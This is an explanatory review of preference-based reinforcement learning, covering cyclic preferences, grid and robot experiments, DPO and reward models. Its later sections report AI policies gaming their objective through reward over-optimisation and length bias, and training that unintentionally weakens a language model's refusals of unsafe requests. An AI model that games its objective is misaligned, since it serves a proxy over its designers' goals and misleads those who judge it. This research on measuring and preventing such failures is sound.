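Repetition won't remove cycles that come from luck. Xu and colleagues prove that policies can beat one another in a cycle even if a single hidden reward determines every verdict and the labeller never makes a mistake. Consider three policies:

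| Policy | Possible returns | Average return | Result of comparing single runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliable | Always 3 | 3.0 | Beats Long shot 60% of the time |
| Long shot | 5 with probability 0.4, otherwise 2 | 3.2 | Beats Favourite 64% of the time |
| Favourite | 4 with probability 0.6, otherwise 1 | 2.8 | Beats Reliable 60% of the time |

Long shot has the highest average return, but the von Neumann winner chooses it only 29% of the time. A reward function can describe the goal here, but solving the game produces a worse policy. Xu and colleagues rule out such cases by assuming that the policy with the higher average return wins more than half its comparisons, by a margin at least proportional to the difference in average return.

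A cycle may also reflect a disagreement that the designer should resolve. When the three judges each care about one feature, the equal mixture gives each judge their favourite behaviour a third of the time. That may be fair if the features are matters of taste. But if stability keeps people from being hurt, the designer should probably require it on every run, even though two of the three judges would sometimes vote for something less stable. A single judge who used the two-out-of-three rule might also abandon it after seeing the cycle, and decide how much speed matters relative to the other features.

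*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) takes a middle course for language models by splitting preferences into a transitive part and a cyclic part. It also changes the balance between them during training, because its designers consider a single fixed equilibrium too limiting. This split could help a designer see how much of the data a reward would miss. In the uneven cycle, for instance, the three winning margins over 50% are 40, 10 and 10 points. They combine a pure cycle of 20 points per pair with a ranking that puts Fast 10 points above Steady and Steady 10 points above Precise. A robot following the ranking alone would choose Fast. The judges would have to decide whether the cyclic part deserves any weight, and a designer could start by showing them the cycle.

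## What do experiments in simple navigation tasks show?

Small navigation tasks are convenient for testing preference learning because attempts take a fraction of a second to simulate and the experimenter knows exactly what the learner should find. The experiments below test whether a learner that is never given the reward can still find a policy that earns a high return.

### A grid where moves often go wrong

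The test in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference* used a 5×5 grid. Each square had a 50% chance of holding a reward, with its size drawn from a standard normal distribution, so about half the rewards were penalties. The robot started in the centre and made 20 moves. On 40% of moves, it went in the opposite direction from the one it chose. A robot that keeps choosing east therefore advances only one square every five moves on average, so luck strongly affects every return.

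Zhang and Ying tested ZPG, which slightly changes the whole policy and has labellers judge whether it improved, and a version that changes one block of parameters at a time. The policy had 100 parameters, one for each of the four moves in each square. Each of the 1,000 updates used 1,000 pairs of attempts, and 1,000 simulated labellers judged every pair. That comes to a million judgements per update and a billion per training run, which would take one person more than 500 years without a break at the drone annotator's pace.

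The table shows the average return of each final policy, with a margin of about 0.09 either way.

| Method | Bradley–Terry judges, 1,000 per pair | Weibull judges, 1,000 per pair | Weibull judges, 100 per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | 1.94 | 2.13 | 2.02 |
| ZPG by blocks | 1.91 | 1.90 | 2.16 |
| Reward model with PPO | 1.80 | 1.72 | 1.63 |
| Online DPO | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 |
| Offline DPO | −4.13 | −4.25 | −4.22 |

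In the first column, the top methods have similar scores. ZPG's range of 1.85 to 2.03 overlaps with the reward model's range of 1.71 to 1.89 and is barely above online DPO's. These ranges come from running each finished policy 100,000 times, so they don't include variation between training runs or between random grids, which may well be larger. The block version's score rose from 1.90 to 2.16 when it had a tenth as many labellers, though having fewer should, if anything, have lowered it. That rise is bigger than the gap between ZPG and online DPO.

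The reward model was also trained on 500,000 pairs, half as many as the other methods used, and all of them came from an untrained policy. Zhang and Ying think the reward model's errors partly explain why PPO did less well.

The grid tests only some effects of luck. It has no rare, very large penalties, so a policy that wins most comparisons will usually also have the higher average return. A grid with one such penalty would show the difference between the methods more clearly.

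### Why did offline DPO do so badly?

Zhang and Ying offer two explanations for offline DPO's return of −4.13. Its loss is valid only when moves have predictable results, and the method stays close to a poor reference policy.

The first explanation isn't enough by itself. As described, online DPO used the same loss on the same unreliable grid and only replaced the fixed reference policy with the current policy. It reached 1.71.

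The second explanation is also incomplete. Suppose the reference policy chose all four moves equally often. The penalty strength β was 0.1, so a policy that always makes the same move in each square has a penalty of at most 20 × 0.1 × log 4 = 2.8. A policy with ZPG's return of 1.94 would therefore score at least about −0.8 after the penalty. The best policy under the penalised objective must score at least as well, so its return before the penalty must also be at least about −0.8, far above −4.13.

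Offline DPO thus performed much worse than its objective allows. Training may have been too slow, or errors caused by luck may have built up because the reference policy stayed fixed. Repeating the experiment without the reversals would help to distinguish these explanations, because offline DPO should do better if luck was the cause.

### A different kind of judge

The other two columns of the table are for labellers who follow a Weibull model instead of a Bradley–Terry model. These labellers notice a difference more easily when the better attempt comes first. If two attempts differ by one point, they pick the better one 75% of the time when it comes first and 71% when it comes second, while Bradley–Terry labellers pick it 73% of the time in either order.

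ZPG used the correct Weibull formula, while the other methods still assumed Bradley–Terry. The other methods' returns fell only slightly, which is unsurprising because the two kinds of judge are so similar. ZPG was never tested with the wrong link function, although its theory depends on knowing the correct one.

Zhang and Ying's text gives 100 labellers per pair for the smaller panel, while a figure caption gives 200. Both numbers are below the 400 or so that their theory suggests for 20-step attempts, yet the final policies were about as good, though returns fluctuated more during training. In another test, they divided the 1,000 labellers among several agents that tested different blocks of parameters at once. Learning was faster with more agents, but each agent had fewer labellers and the final policy was worse.

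### Another method on the same kind of grid

Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues (2025), in *Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning*, repeated this design with a method of their own. It trains the policy directly and has no reference policy. For a preferred attempt τ⁺ and a rejected attempt τ⁻, the loss is

loss = −log σ(α log π(τ⁺) − α log π(τ⁻))

where π(τ) is the product of the probabilities that the policy gives to the moves in the attempt.

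Each verdict was the majority vote of 500 simulated labellers. If two attempts differ by 0.3 points, a single Bradley–Terry labeller picks the better one 57% of the time, but a majority of 500 picks it more than 99% of the time. The learner therefore received almost error-free verdicts, but no information about how close each vote was.

Khorasani and colleagues' learning curves from five training runs show that the method learned faster and collected more reward than PPO with a reward model, even when the reward model's training data doubled from 200,000 to 400,000 steps. The method performed nearly as well as PPO trained on the true reward.

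Their comparison with ZPG is less conclusive. Zhang and Ying's code was not available, so Khorasani and colleagues wrote their own version, which they couldn't tune beyond the modest results they report. If this version received only majority verdicts, it lacked the exact vote shares that ZPG relies on. Either way, no one has independently replicated ZPG's lead in the original experiment.

The new method was also sensitive to α. It worked best at 0.001, learned almost nothing at 1 and got worse again at very small values. A value of 1 is probably too high because the loss then falls to 0.01 once the preferred attempt is 100 times as probable as the rejected one. Over 20 moves, that takes a factor of only 1.26 per move, so training can almost stop while the policy is still close to random.

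### Finding a goal that was not in the training data

In the experiments above, the agent trains and performs on the same grid with the same rewards. Dong and colleagues wanted an agent that could reach a new goal without further training. They used DarkRoom, a 10×10 grid with a hidden goal. The agent has 100 steps, and at each step it can move in one of four directions or stay where it is. They trained on 80 randomly chosen goals and tested on 20 others.

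The policy is a transformer, the type of network used in language models. Its input includes the agent's current square and a *context*, D, a record of comparisons from the current task. For a new goal, the agent receives a new context and the policy's parameters stay the same, much as a language model can follow examples in a prompt. Researchers call this in-context learning.

In one version, each comparison is between two moves from the same square. The loss follows from DPO's closed-form solution, with a score for each move in place of the reward and a policy, T, that also depends on the context. Dong and colleagues use a reference policy that chooses all moves equally often, so it cancels along with Z. For a preferred move a⁺ and a rejected move a⁻, this leaves

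loss = −log σ(β log T(a⁺|s, D) − β log T(a⁻|s, D))

One of the paper's intermediate formulas has ratios of logarithms where this derivation has logarithms of ratios, but both arrive at the same final loss. Apart from the context, that loss is the CPL loss for segments of one action. As in CPL, Dong and colleagues multiply the rejected move's log-probability by a factor λ below 1. In DarkRoom, performance fell as λ increased.

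### A judge who already knows the way

The program that judged individual steps compared the advantages of the two moves under the optimal policy, so that policy had to be known before the agent started learning. If the agent earns a point for every time step it spends at the goal, a move towards the goal has an advantage of 0, staying still has −1 and a move away has −2. With these values, the program picks a move towards the goal over a move away from it 88% of the time.

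Dong and colleagues also say an attempt ends when the agent reaches the goal. The verdicts can't have followed that rule, because without discounting, every move that left enough time to reach the goal would be equally good.

Picking out one square from 100 takes 6.6 bits of information, and a verdict that is right 88% of the time can supply up to 0.47 bits. An ideal learner might therefore need only about 15 well-chosen verdicts, while a full-length context contains 100. The recorded path provides a second clue, because the agent makes the preferred move after each comparison and the judge therefore steers it towards the goal.

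Training used 1,000 recorded attempts per goal, which gave up to 8 million preference judgments in total. In testing, the policy received context from low-, medium- or high-quality behaviour. It matched a rival trained on full rewards and optimal moves when the context was high-quality, but the rival did better with poorer context. The policy performed about as well as a version that received comparisons as context but learned from optimal moves.

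In a second version, which uses preferences between whole attempts, Dong and colleagues return to learning a reward. One transformer reads a labelled pair of attempts and estimates a reward for each step, so that the preferred attempt has the higher total. An existing method then trains the policy on the estimated rewards. Training used 5,000 labelled pairs per goal, or 400,000 in total.

For a new goal, this agent receives one labelled pair and one unlabelled attempt. With only one label, most of the information about the goal must come from where the recorded attempts went. Dong and colleagues present the DarkRoom results for this version only as a graph, without scores or discussion. Shuffling the labels in the context would show how much they contribute.

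### Would a constant reward do as well?

In *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, Shin, Brown and Dragan (2021) ran a similar check for learning from recordings alone. They replaced every reward in 17 standard datasets with either zero or the dataset's average reward, neither of which contains any information about the task. They then trained policies as usual.

In 12 of the 17 cases, performance fell by less than 25%, and in some it rose. On one dataset from a simulated hopping robot, training with a constant reward led to a score of 1,127, compared with 1,046 for the true reward. Shin and colleagues explain that many algorithms for learning from recordings partly imitate them, and that the algorithm that produced these scores only imitates when all rewards are zero. If the recordings already show good behaviour, imitation may be enough. An experiment on such data can therefore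 appear to show successful reward learning even when the learned reward contributed nothing.

Two maze datasets passed the check. In both, a program must push a ball towards a fixed target, but in the recordings the ball travels between random points.

| Maze | True reward | Average reward everywhere | Zero everywhere | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller (Umaze) | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 |
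| Larger (Medium) | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 |

Shin and colleagues then hid the true reward and had a program use it to choose the better of two clips without error. Their method started with five random pairs, then added one pair at a time, each time the one on which several learned reward models disagreed most. A standard algorithm trained the final policy on the learned reward, so this is a two-stage method.

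On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and a policy trained on the true reward scores 100, the method scored 93.5 in the smaller maze after 10 comparisons and 86.4 in the larger one after 15. When the pairs were chosen at random, the scores were 78.2 and 71.6. With 15 comparisons in the smaller maze, the policy performed nearly as well as one trained on the true reward for a million recorded steps. The comparisons mattered, since training with a constant reward led to a score of only 13 in the smaller maze and below 0 in the larger one.

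Such a small number of comparisons can be enough because the hidden reward depends only on the distance to one point. Each correct comparison shows roughly which clip was nearer the target. If each one halved the area where the target could be, ten would narrow it to about a thousandth of the maze. Shin and colleagues suggest that the larger maze was harder because only the destination matters, so it is difficult to learn from comparisons of paths.

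Another test had no hidden reward. One of the researchers compared clips from an open maze by eye and preferred counter-clockwise laps. The trained policy drove such laps, although the recordings never showed a full one. This is closer to how designers would use comparisons in practice, but without a reward to score the result, the evidence consists of pictures of the robot's path.

### A judge with a slightly different goal

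In *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026) simulated a less reliable rater, which judges by an estimate of the true reward that contains random errors. One setting controls the size of these errors, and another controls how consistently the rater follows its estimate. One of their tasks was RiverSwim, in which a swimmer can drift downstream to a small reward or swim against the current to a large one.

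The learner starts with 1,000 labelled pairs and keeps a probability distribution over the possible rewards and effects of each move. In each round, it draws two guesses from this distribution, each covering both rewards and effects, works out the best policy for each guess, runs both policies and asks the rater which run was better. Unlike a direct method, it learns a reward.

Agnihotri and colleagues measured how far the final policy's average return fell short of the best possible. Over five runs, their method had a smaller shortfall than two earlier methods, and the shortfall shrank further with more initial pairs or a more competent rater. The method also did better than DPO and IPO in a separate comparison.

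However, the earlier methods had less information. One received no initial pairs, and DPO and IPO learned only from a fixed set of pairs. The experimenters also gave the new method the rater's level of competence. When they gave it the wrong level, it did worse but still beat the earlier methods. It also beat them when the rater always chose the attempt with the higher estimated reward, even though it was designed to allow for occasional mistakes.

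In the main comparison, the rater was typically off by only 0.02 on each weight in the reward function, in tasks where rewards range from 0 to 1. The rater's goal was therefore almost the same as the one used for scoring.

### The experiments side by side

| Experiment | Task | Source of verdicts | Number of verdicts | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and Ying | 5×5 grid, 20 steps, 40% of moves reversed | Hidden return with random errors | 1 million per update | Reward model with PPO, online DPO, offline DPO | 1.94 for ZPG, against 1.80, 1.71 and −4.13 |
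| Khorasani and colleagues | Same kind of grid | Majority of 500 simulated labellers | 500 votes per pair | Reward model with PPO, online DPO, ZPG, PPO on the true reward | Better than the reward model, close to PPO on the true reward |
| Dong and colleagues, single moves | DarkRoom, new goal, 100 steps | Optimal policy's advantage | Up to 8 million in training, up to 100 per new goal | Policy trained on rewards and optimal moves | Equal with high-quality contexts, otherwise behind |
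| Dong and colleagues, whole attempts | DarkRoom, new goal, 100 steps | Hidden return with random errors | 400,000 in training, 1 per new goal | As above | Shown only as a graph |
| Shin and colleagues | Two mazes | Hidden return without errors | 10 and 15 | True reward, constant reward, random pairs | 93.5 and 86.4, where the true reward gives 100 |
| Agnihotri and colleagues | RiverSwim | Rater's estimate of the reward | 1,000 at the start, then 1 per round | Two earlier methods, DPO, IPO | Smallest shortfall |

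Only the first three rows cover methods that train a policy without learning a reward. The most efficient result is from the mazes, where a two-stage method used an error-free judge.

### What a hidden reward leaves untested

In almost every row, the same hidden reward both produced the verdicts and scored the results. The experiments therefore measure how well a method recovers a goal that somebody has already written down. They don't test whether comparisons are easier to design than rewards, because the results don't account for the designer's effort. On the 5×5 grid, the goal is a list of 25 numbers, about half of them zero, so a designer who knew them could type them in instead of collecting a billion verdicts.

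Experiments that use a hidden reward to judge comparisons also can't show whether comparisons would catch a mistake in that reward. Suppose the designer of a grid forgets to penalise driving over ice. The program's verdicts and the final score are both based on this reward, so a robot that slides around on the ice could still receive good verdicts and a perfect score.

Replacing the program with an AI judge doesn't necessarily help. Dong and colleagues asked language models to compare 100 pairs of DarkRoom attempts. Several open models did poorly because they miscounted visits to the goal, while GPT-4.1, which could run code, judged every pair correctly. But the prompt stated the goal's location and the scoring rule, so the model only had to calculate the hidden reward.

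The simulated verdicts are also unusually consistent. A single score explains them all, and their errors usually follow a formula that the learner assumes. In the delivery game with human judges, by contrast, even the better account predicted individual answers only slightly better than chance. Good results in these experiments may therefore not carry over to people. Failures are easier to interpret, because a method that can't recover a simple goal from a billion consistent verdicts is unlikely to do so from a few hundred human ones.

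### How to test whether comparisons are easier to design

A fair comparison of the two approaches would require people to design both the reward functions and the preference questions. Researchers could describe a goal in plain words, such as delivering parcels promptly without alarming pedestrians, and randomly assign participants to two groups. One group would write reward functions. The other would decide which attempts to compare, how long the clips should be and what question to ask, and then answer that question for each pair. Both groups would have the same simulator, amount of computing and number of working hours, including time spent on ideas they abandon.

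The researchers would have people who had no part in the design judge the finished policies, rather than write a reward to score them. These judges would watch complete attempts without knowing which group produced each policy, and judge them against the original description. Since this might favour the group that had worked with comparisons, the researchers should also count late parcels and near misses. They should test the policies in new layouts too, because many rewards in the Hungry Thirsty study worked in one layout and failed in another.

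Researchers could use the comparison group's preferences to train two policies, one through a reward model and one directly. This would separate the benefit of using comparisons from the benefit of leaving out the reward model. Training on shuffled preferences would serve the same purpose as the constant-reward check. A third group could ask a language model to write and revise the reward, since hand-written rewards are no longer the strongest baseline.

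The study would need more participants than most human experiments so far. In the Hungry Thirsty study, 14 of 30 people (47%) wrote a reward that encoded the task. If comparisons raised the success rate to 70%, researchers would need about 70 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Participants should also log every change they make and the reason for it. If the comparison group's policies are better after the same number of hours, comparisons were the easier way to specify that goal. If its policies are no better and it spent those hours rewording the question and recutting the clips, comparisons only replaced the work of designing a reward with the work of designing questions and clips.

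## Do the results hold with human judges, harder tasks and longer training?

Policies trained on people's comparisons have controlled real walking robots and drones. Some of these policies learned directly from the comparisons. Others learned from a reward model fitted to them, so their success is evidence that learning from comparisons works, but not that it works without a reward model.

### A million comparisons of routes around obstacles

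In *CHOP*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2026) collected the largest set of human judgements, on routes for robots that navigate by camera. They started from recordings of a person steering a robot among pedestrians. For each of 187,920 camera images, they prepared four possible routes: the one the robot had taken, the same route rotated left, the same route rotated right, and one based on an annotator's advice about which side to favour. Annotators then saw two of these routes drawn on the image and picked the safer or more suitable one.

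Four routes make six pairs, which gave 1,127,520 comparisons. At the drone annotator's pace, this would take more than 5,000 hours, although routes on a still image are probably quicker to judge than video clips. Eight people did the work. Two judged each scene independently, and they agreed 79.3% of the time.

Seneviratne and colleagues used the comparisons to train three existing navigation networks in two ways. The first method needs no reward model and trains the network to imitate the route that won the most comparisons. The second uses the Bradley–Terry formula to fit a reward model to all the comparisons, then adjusts the network so that its routes score higher, with a penalty for moving away from the original network. As a control, a third version imitated the recorded routes.

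A four-legged robot then tried to reach a goal in three places: an open room with an approaching pedestrian, a corridor with glass walls, and a narrow passage between desks. Three networks from each kind of training made five attempts in each place, for a total of 45 attempts per kind.

| Training | Reached the goal | Collisions or safety interventions per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating recorded routes | 9 of 45 (20%) | 0.96 |
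| Imitating winning routes | 22 of 45 (49%) | 0.53 |
| Learned reward | 25 of 45 (56%) | 0.21 |

The comparisons clearly helped, but the trials don't show that policies trained with the learned reward reached the goal more often than imitation policies did, because chance could easily produce a difference of three successes. The learned-reward policies had fewer collisions and interventions, but the whole improvement came from one network, which went from 15 to none, while the other two barely changed. The published results also contain errors. One average implies 5.5 collisions or interventions in five attempts, and another puts average route completion at 20% even though two of the five attempts reached the goal.

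A larger test on held-out recordings is better evidence. Compared with the control, imitating winners reduced near-collisions by 49.7% on average, and the learned reward by 53.1%. The learned reward did slightly better for all three networks.

Seneviratne and colleagues attribute this lead to the information that imitation discards. If one of the losing routes runs into a wall, imitating the winner doesn't teach the network that this route is worse than the other losers. But DPO and CPL also use every comparison, without a reward model. The experiment didn't include them, so the lead may come from using all the comparisons rather than from learning a reward.

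### Learning from a pilot's corrections

Corrections can serve as comparisons, as they did for the navigators in simulated buildings. In *Deployable Vision-driven UAV River Navigation via Human-in-the-loop Preference Alignment*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) used corrections to train a drone to follow a river. A human overseer watched five simulated flights and stepped in only when a move was unsafe or clearly inefficient. The overseer replaced 144 of the 846 moves, or 17%.

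The same corrections trained four preference-based policies:

- SPAR-P is a direct method. It makes the overseer's move more probable relative to the drone's, using the CPL loss for a single action.
- SPAR-D is also direct, but uses the DPO loss.
- SPAR-R trains a reward model on the corrections, then uses it to update the policy at the moves that the overseer left alone.
- SPAR-H combines SPAR-P at the corrected moves with SPAR-R at the others.

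The hybrid, SPAR-H, earned the highest average reward, measured as the number of new stretches of river the drone visited, and varied least between starting positions. SPAR-P came second, ahead of two methods that imitated the overseer. SPAR-R stayed close to the untrained policy, and SPAR-D also did poorly. The paper shows the averages in a chart and doesn't give success rates.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the reference policy made DPO too cautious with so few corrections. For example, if the drone gives its own move a probability of 0.90 and the overseer's move 0.05, the SPAR-P update starts with a weight of 0.95 because the policy strongly prefers the wrong move. The DPO update starts at 0.5, as it does for every pair, because the policy and its reference are still identical. By the time the two moves are equally probable, the SPAR-P weight has fallen to 0.5 and the DPO weight to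 0.05. The program regularly renewed the reference in this experiment, which resets the DPO weight to 0.5 but still doesn't give extra weight to the worst mistakes.

The hybrid's lead over SPAR-P may overstate the value of adding a reward model. The hybrid's reward estimator had already been trained before the corrections arrived, apparently on the same simulator reward used to score the results. SPAR-P had no such estimator. The final test also reused the five starting positions from the training flights.

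SPAR-H then flew 1.7 km along the Wabash River in Indiana, making 377 moves over five flights. It retrained every ten moves if there were new corrections. The overseer corrected 23% of moves overall, and fewer towards the end. Some of that decline may be because the later flights apparently covered different stretches of river, which could have been easier. No other method flew the river for comparison.

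### Acrobatics through a reward model

The drone policies that Merk and colleagues trained for the powerloop all used a reward, either hand-written or learned. Their method trains five reward networks and treats disagreement among them as uncertainty. If the networks give clip A an average total of m_A with a spread of s_A, and clip B an average of m_B with a spread of s_B, the predicted chance of preferring A is

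Φ((m_A − m_B) / √(s_A² + s_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. If A leads by 1 point and both spreads are 1, the chance is 76%. With spreads of 3 it falls to 59%, so the method makes weaker predictions when its networks disagree. The policy also earns a bonus for visiting states where they disagree, which produces clips that are useful to label. Before each refit, the program resets the network that did worst on the newest verdicts.

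The main comparison used 1,000 verdicts from a program that followed the hand-written reward. Policies trained with this method averaged 382 on that reward, which is 88.4% of the 432 reached by training on the reward itself. An earlier reward-model method averaged 239, or 55.2%. Each average comes from only three training runs, with standard deviations between 81 and 191, so the true gap could be much smaller. The experimenters also used the hand-written reward to find the best score during each run, which a designer with only human verdicts couldn't do.

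All four training methods produced policies that could fly the loop on a real drone, even the one that scored 239. For the policy trained on 1,000 human answers, the annotator chose which version to fly. Merk and colleagues show photographs of the flights but don't report how many attempts succeeded. The clearest evidence that comparisons can specify a new manoeuvre is a policy trained only on human comparisons, which flew a vertical figure-of-eight for which nobody had written a reward.

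### Direct methods on other tasks

Some of the best evidence for training directly on human verdicts comes from An and colleagues, whose policies learned to imitate preferred segments from at most 500 human judgements per task. On the walking, running and hopping tasks, their direct method led a single reward-model method, used throughout, by an average of 11 points. The lead would be about 6 points if a designer could pick the better of the two reward-model methods for each dataset. The direct method was ahead on three of the six datasets and slightly behind on the other three.

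On two datasets of a robot arm doing a series of kitchen tasks, such as opening a microwave, the direct method averaged 51.0, compared with 44.1 for the better reward-model method and 54.7 for training on the true reward. The human judges had instructions about which behaviour to prefer, such as keeping a hopping robot balanced, and the benchmark's own reward was used to score the policies. The experiment therefore tests learning from noisy human answers more than learning goals that people chose themselves.

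An and colleagues repeated the test, replacing the human judges with a program that always preferred the segment with the higher reward. The direct method did about as well as it had with human judges, but one of the reward-model methods did much worse. Results with simulated judges therefore can't reliably predict results with people, even when the simulated judge makes no mistakes.

Assmus and colleagues tested SP3O on harder tasks, but not with human judges. They varied the length of each attempt on three simulated robots. As attempts grew longer, SP3O's average reward per step rose for an ant-like robot and a swimmer and stayed level for a running robot. ZPG, which compares whole attempts, got worse on all three. They compared only methods that train directly from verdicts, so the results don't show how SP3O would fare against a reward model. They also left out robots that often fall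 before time runs out.

One person working without a break at the drone annotator's pace would need about six years to give the verdicts for all 100 updates with the longest attempts and 20-step segments. Assmus and colleagues acknowledge that SP3O needs verdicts throughout training and suggest using rules or AI models as judges.

They also trained GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion parameters, to write less toxic text. A toxicity classifier compared individual sentences for SP3O and whole passages for online DPO. SP3O reduced toxicity more for the same amount of change from the original model. When each passage grew from 64 to 256 tokens, SP3O learned faster and online DPO learned more slowly. However, the same classifier also scored the results, so a model could have scored well by exploiting the classifier's errors rather than by writing less toxic text.

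### A research agent trained on an evaluator's choices

Agents that search the web face longer tasks, in which one attempt may involve dozens of searches and page visits. In *OffSeeker*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained such an agent from a model with 8 billion parameters. The model first learned to imitate 33,000 successful attempts. It then made several attempts at each new question, and an AI evaluator scored them for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. The researchers paired each of the two best attempts with each of the two worst, which gave up to four pairs per question. They removed ties and used DPO to train the agent on the remaining pairs, about 21,000 in total, without a separate reward model.

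| Benchmark | After imitation | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 47.6 | 51.5 |
| BrowseComp-ZH | 24.2 | 26.6 |
| BrowseComp | 10.6 | 12.8 |
| HLE | 11.7 | 13.8 |
| XBench-DeepSearch | 48.0 | 49.0 |
| WebWalkerQA | 60.0 | 61.7 |

DPO improved every score, by 2.2 points on average, and it also helped versions with 4 billion and 14 billion parameters. The individual gains are small. The 3.9-point gain on GAIA amounts to four questions in the 103-question subset used. In a separate test of how much text the agent can keep in view, OffSeeker scored 56.3% on GAIA at the largest setting, almost five points above its main result, which is a larger difference than the gain from DPO.

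Zhou and colleagues argue that agents of this kind don't need online reinforcement learning, in which the agent keeps searching the live web during training. Fifty steps of online training cost them about $350 in search fees, while DPO training incurred none. But producing the DPO pairs also requires searches. Making at least four attempts on each of 5,250 questions would cost about $315, assuming 15 searches per attempt as they do elsewhere. Other researchers can reuse the published pairs without paying for these searches.

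The evaluator's numerical scores could also have served as a reward. This experiment therefore shows more about avoiding online training than about avoiding rewards.

### Does removing the reward model stop an agent from gaming its objective?

An agent games its objective when it raises its score in ways that don't help, or even harm, what the designer wanted. With a learned reward, this often appears as *over-optimisation*, where the score keeps rising while the behaviour first improves and then gets worse.

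In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimisation in language models. They used a fixed reward model in place of human judges to label data for a second reward model. They then optimised a policy against the second model and tracked its score under the first. Too much optimisation lowered that score, and the size of the second model predictably affected how the score changed with optimisation.

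Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that DPO has the same problem, even though it has no reinforcement learning stage that searches for high scores from a reward model. They trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise online posts, using DPO, IPO and a third direct method called SLiC. They ran each method with seven penalty strengths and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with human-written ones.

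Quality rose and then fell as the policies moved away from the reference policy. If d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, the win rate approximately followed the curve that Gao and colleagues had found for reinforcement learning on a reward model:

quality = d × (a − b log d)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the data. With a = 2 and b = 1, for example, quality is 2.0 at d = 1, peaks at 2.7 when d = 2.7, and falls to 1.7 at d = 5.4. A weaker penalty lets the policy reach larger values of d.

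More training can therefore make a policy worse, even before it has seen all the data once. With weak penalties, most policies reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the data, then declined while they kept moving away from the reference policy. IPO was less prone to this than DPO, as its designers had predicted, and the largest model declined less than the smallest. These models are small by current standards, so the experiment doesn't show how much larger ones would decline.

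Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the loss, which leaves too much undecided, as in the earlier example with three exits. A policy may also come to rely on a simple feature that winners tend to share. Human judges often favour longer summaries, and weaker models relied more heavily on length. On the grid, a policy trained only on wins for route B over route A could learn to prefer long routes, because B has more steps. Penalising length changed which policies did best but didn't prevent over-optimisation.

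Designers can't rely on training metrics to detect when a policy's output is poor. With DPO and SLiC, a policy whose implicit reward ranked pairs of summaries accurately could still write poor ones, and ranking accuracy had little or no correlation with summary quality. A low training loss didn't predict good summaries either. To decide when to stop training, a designer needs someone to judge new output from the policy.

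Training without a reward model removes one way to game an objective, but the policy can still exploit patterns in the verdicts. This evidence comes from text tasks. The robot experiments above don't measure how quality changes as a policy moves away from its reference, so they can't show whether quality would follow the same curve.

### How preferred behaviour can become less probable

Because DPO's loss depends only on a ratio, preferred responses can become less probable. Rafailov and colleagues found that win rates improved at first as the preferred summaries became less probable, and worsened only when their probability fell further.

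This effect, which *Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) calls likelihood displacement, can also do serious harm. The paper describes training that moved probability from preferred responses to responses with the opposite meaning. It reports that this can make a language model less likely to refuse unsafe requests, even when the training data is meant to teach refusal. It attributes the effect to similarity between the preferred and rejected responses.

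A policy with one adjustable number, k, shows how similarity can do this. Suppose a fork has three exits, and the policy gives each exit a probability proportional to e^(k × angle), with angles measured to the right in units of 30 degrees. Route A is straight ahead at 0, route B is slightly right at 1, and a third exit is far right at 3. With k = 0, each exit has a probability of 33%.

Verdicts for B over A raise k. At k = 1, B is 2.7 times as probable as A, and the DPO loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.31. But B's probability has fallen to 11%, while the third exit's is now 84%. This policy represents A and B so similarly that it can separate them only by a change that favours the third exit much more. If B were at 3 and the third exit at 1, the same increase in k would raise B's probability to 84%.

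Even in real networks, which have millions of adjustable numbers, the probabilities of responses with similar internal representations can rise or fall together. *Unintentional Unalignment* proposes a similarity score based on those representations, and removing the pairs with the highest scores prevented the loss of refusals. Another remedy is the term that Liu and colleagues added to their navigator's loss in 2026, which here would penalise any fall in B's probability.

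Filtering out similar pairs can be compatible with asking about near-ties, because routes A and B can have almost equal returns while taking the robot through very different squares. The pairs to avoid are those whose behaviours the network can barely distinguish.

### When a learned reward can't train a new policy

One argument for keeping a reward model is that a designer can reuse it. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues tested this in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (2023). They trained a policy and a reward model together, froze the reward model, and used it to train a new policy from scratch. They used a program as the judge and scored both policies with the true reward.

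On a simulated running robot, giving the first policy more practice between rounds of comparison made it better but made the new policies worse. The experiment used ten runs for each amount of practice, with five new policies in each run. A skilled first policy produces mostly good segments, so the comparisons contain little about poor running or how to recover from it. McKinney and colleagues suggest that the reward model then gives bad guidance to a new policy early in training, when it spends most of its time in those situations.

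In a second experiment, an agent had to stay in one of two connected rooms, and the first policy rarely visited the other room. Because few segments came from that other room, a single reward network sometimes wrongly scored it higher than any part of the correct one. Some new policies went there and earned almost nothing. Averaging five reward networks lowered these mistaken scores, and every new policy then did at least as well as the first. The extra practice didn't clearly cause such failures in simple tasks like this, so the two experiments may involve different problems.

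Checking only the policy that trained alongside the reward model would have missed both failures. McKinney and colleagues argue that a method that passes only this check has learned a policy, using the reward as a training aid. If so, the two-stage route offers less than it seems to, because the designer gets a working policy but not a reward that others can safely use.

A direct method can't fail in this way because it produces no separate reward to reuse. But its data has the same gap, so a robot trained directly on segments of good running also learns little about recovering from a stumble.

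### Problems that come from the verdicts

A single answer to "which is better?" can be hard to give and hard to interpret. *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot that must move toast to a plate with a spatula. In one attempt it handles the toast with its gripper, which is unhygienic. In another it uses the spatula but drops the toast. Annotators asked to pick the better attempt must decide which mistake matters more, and they may disagree.

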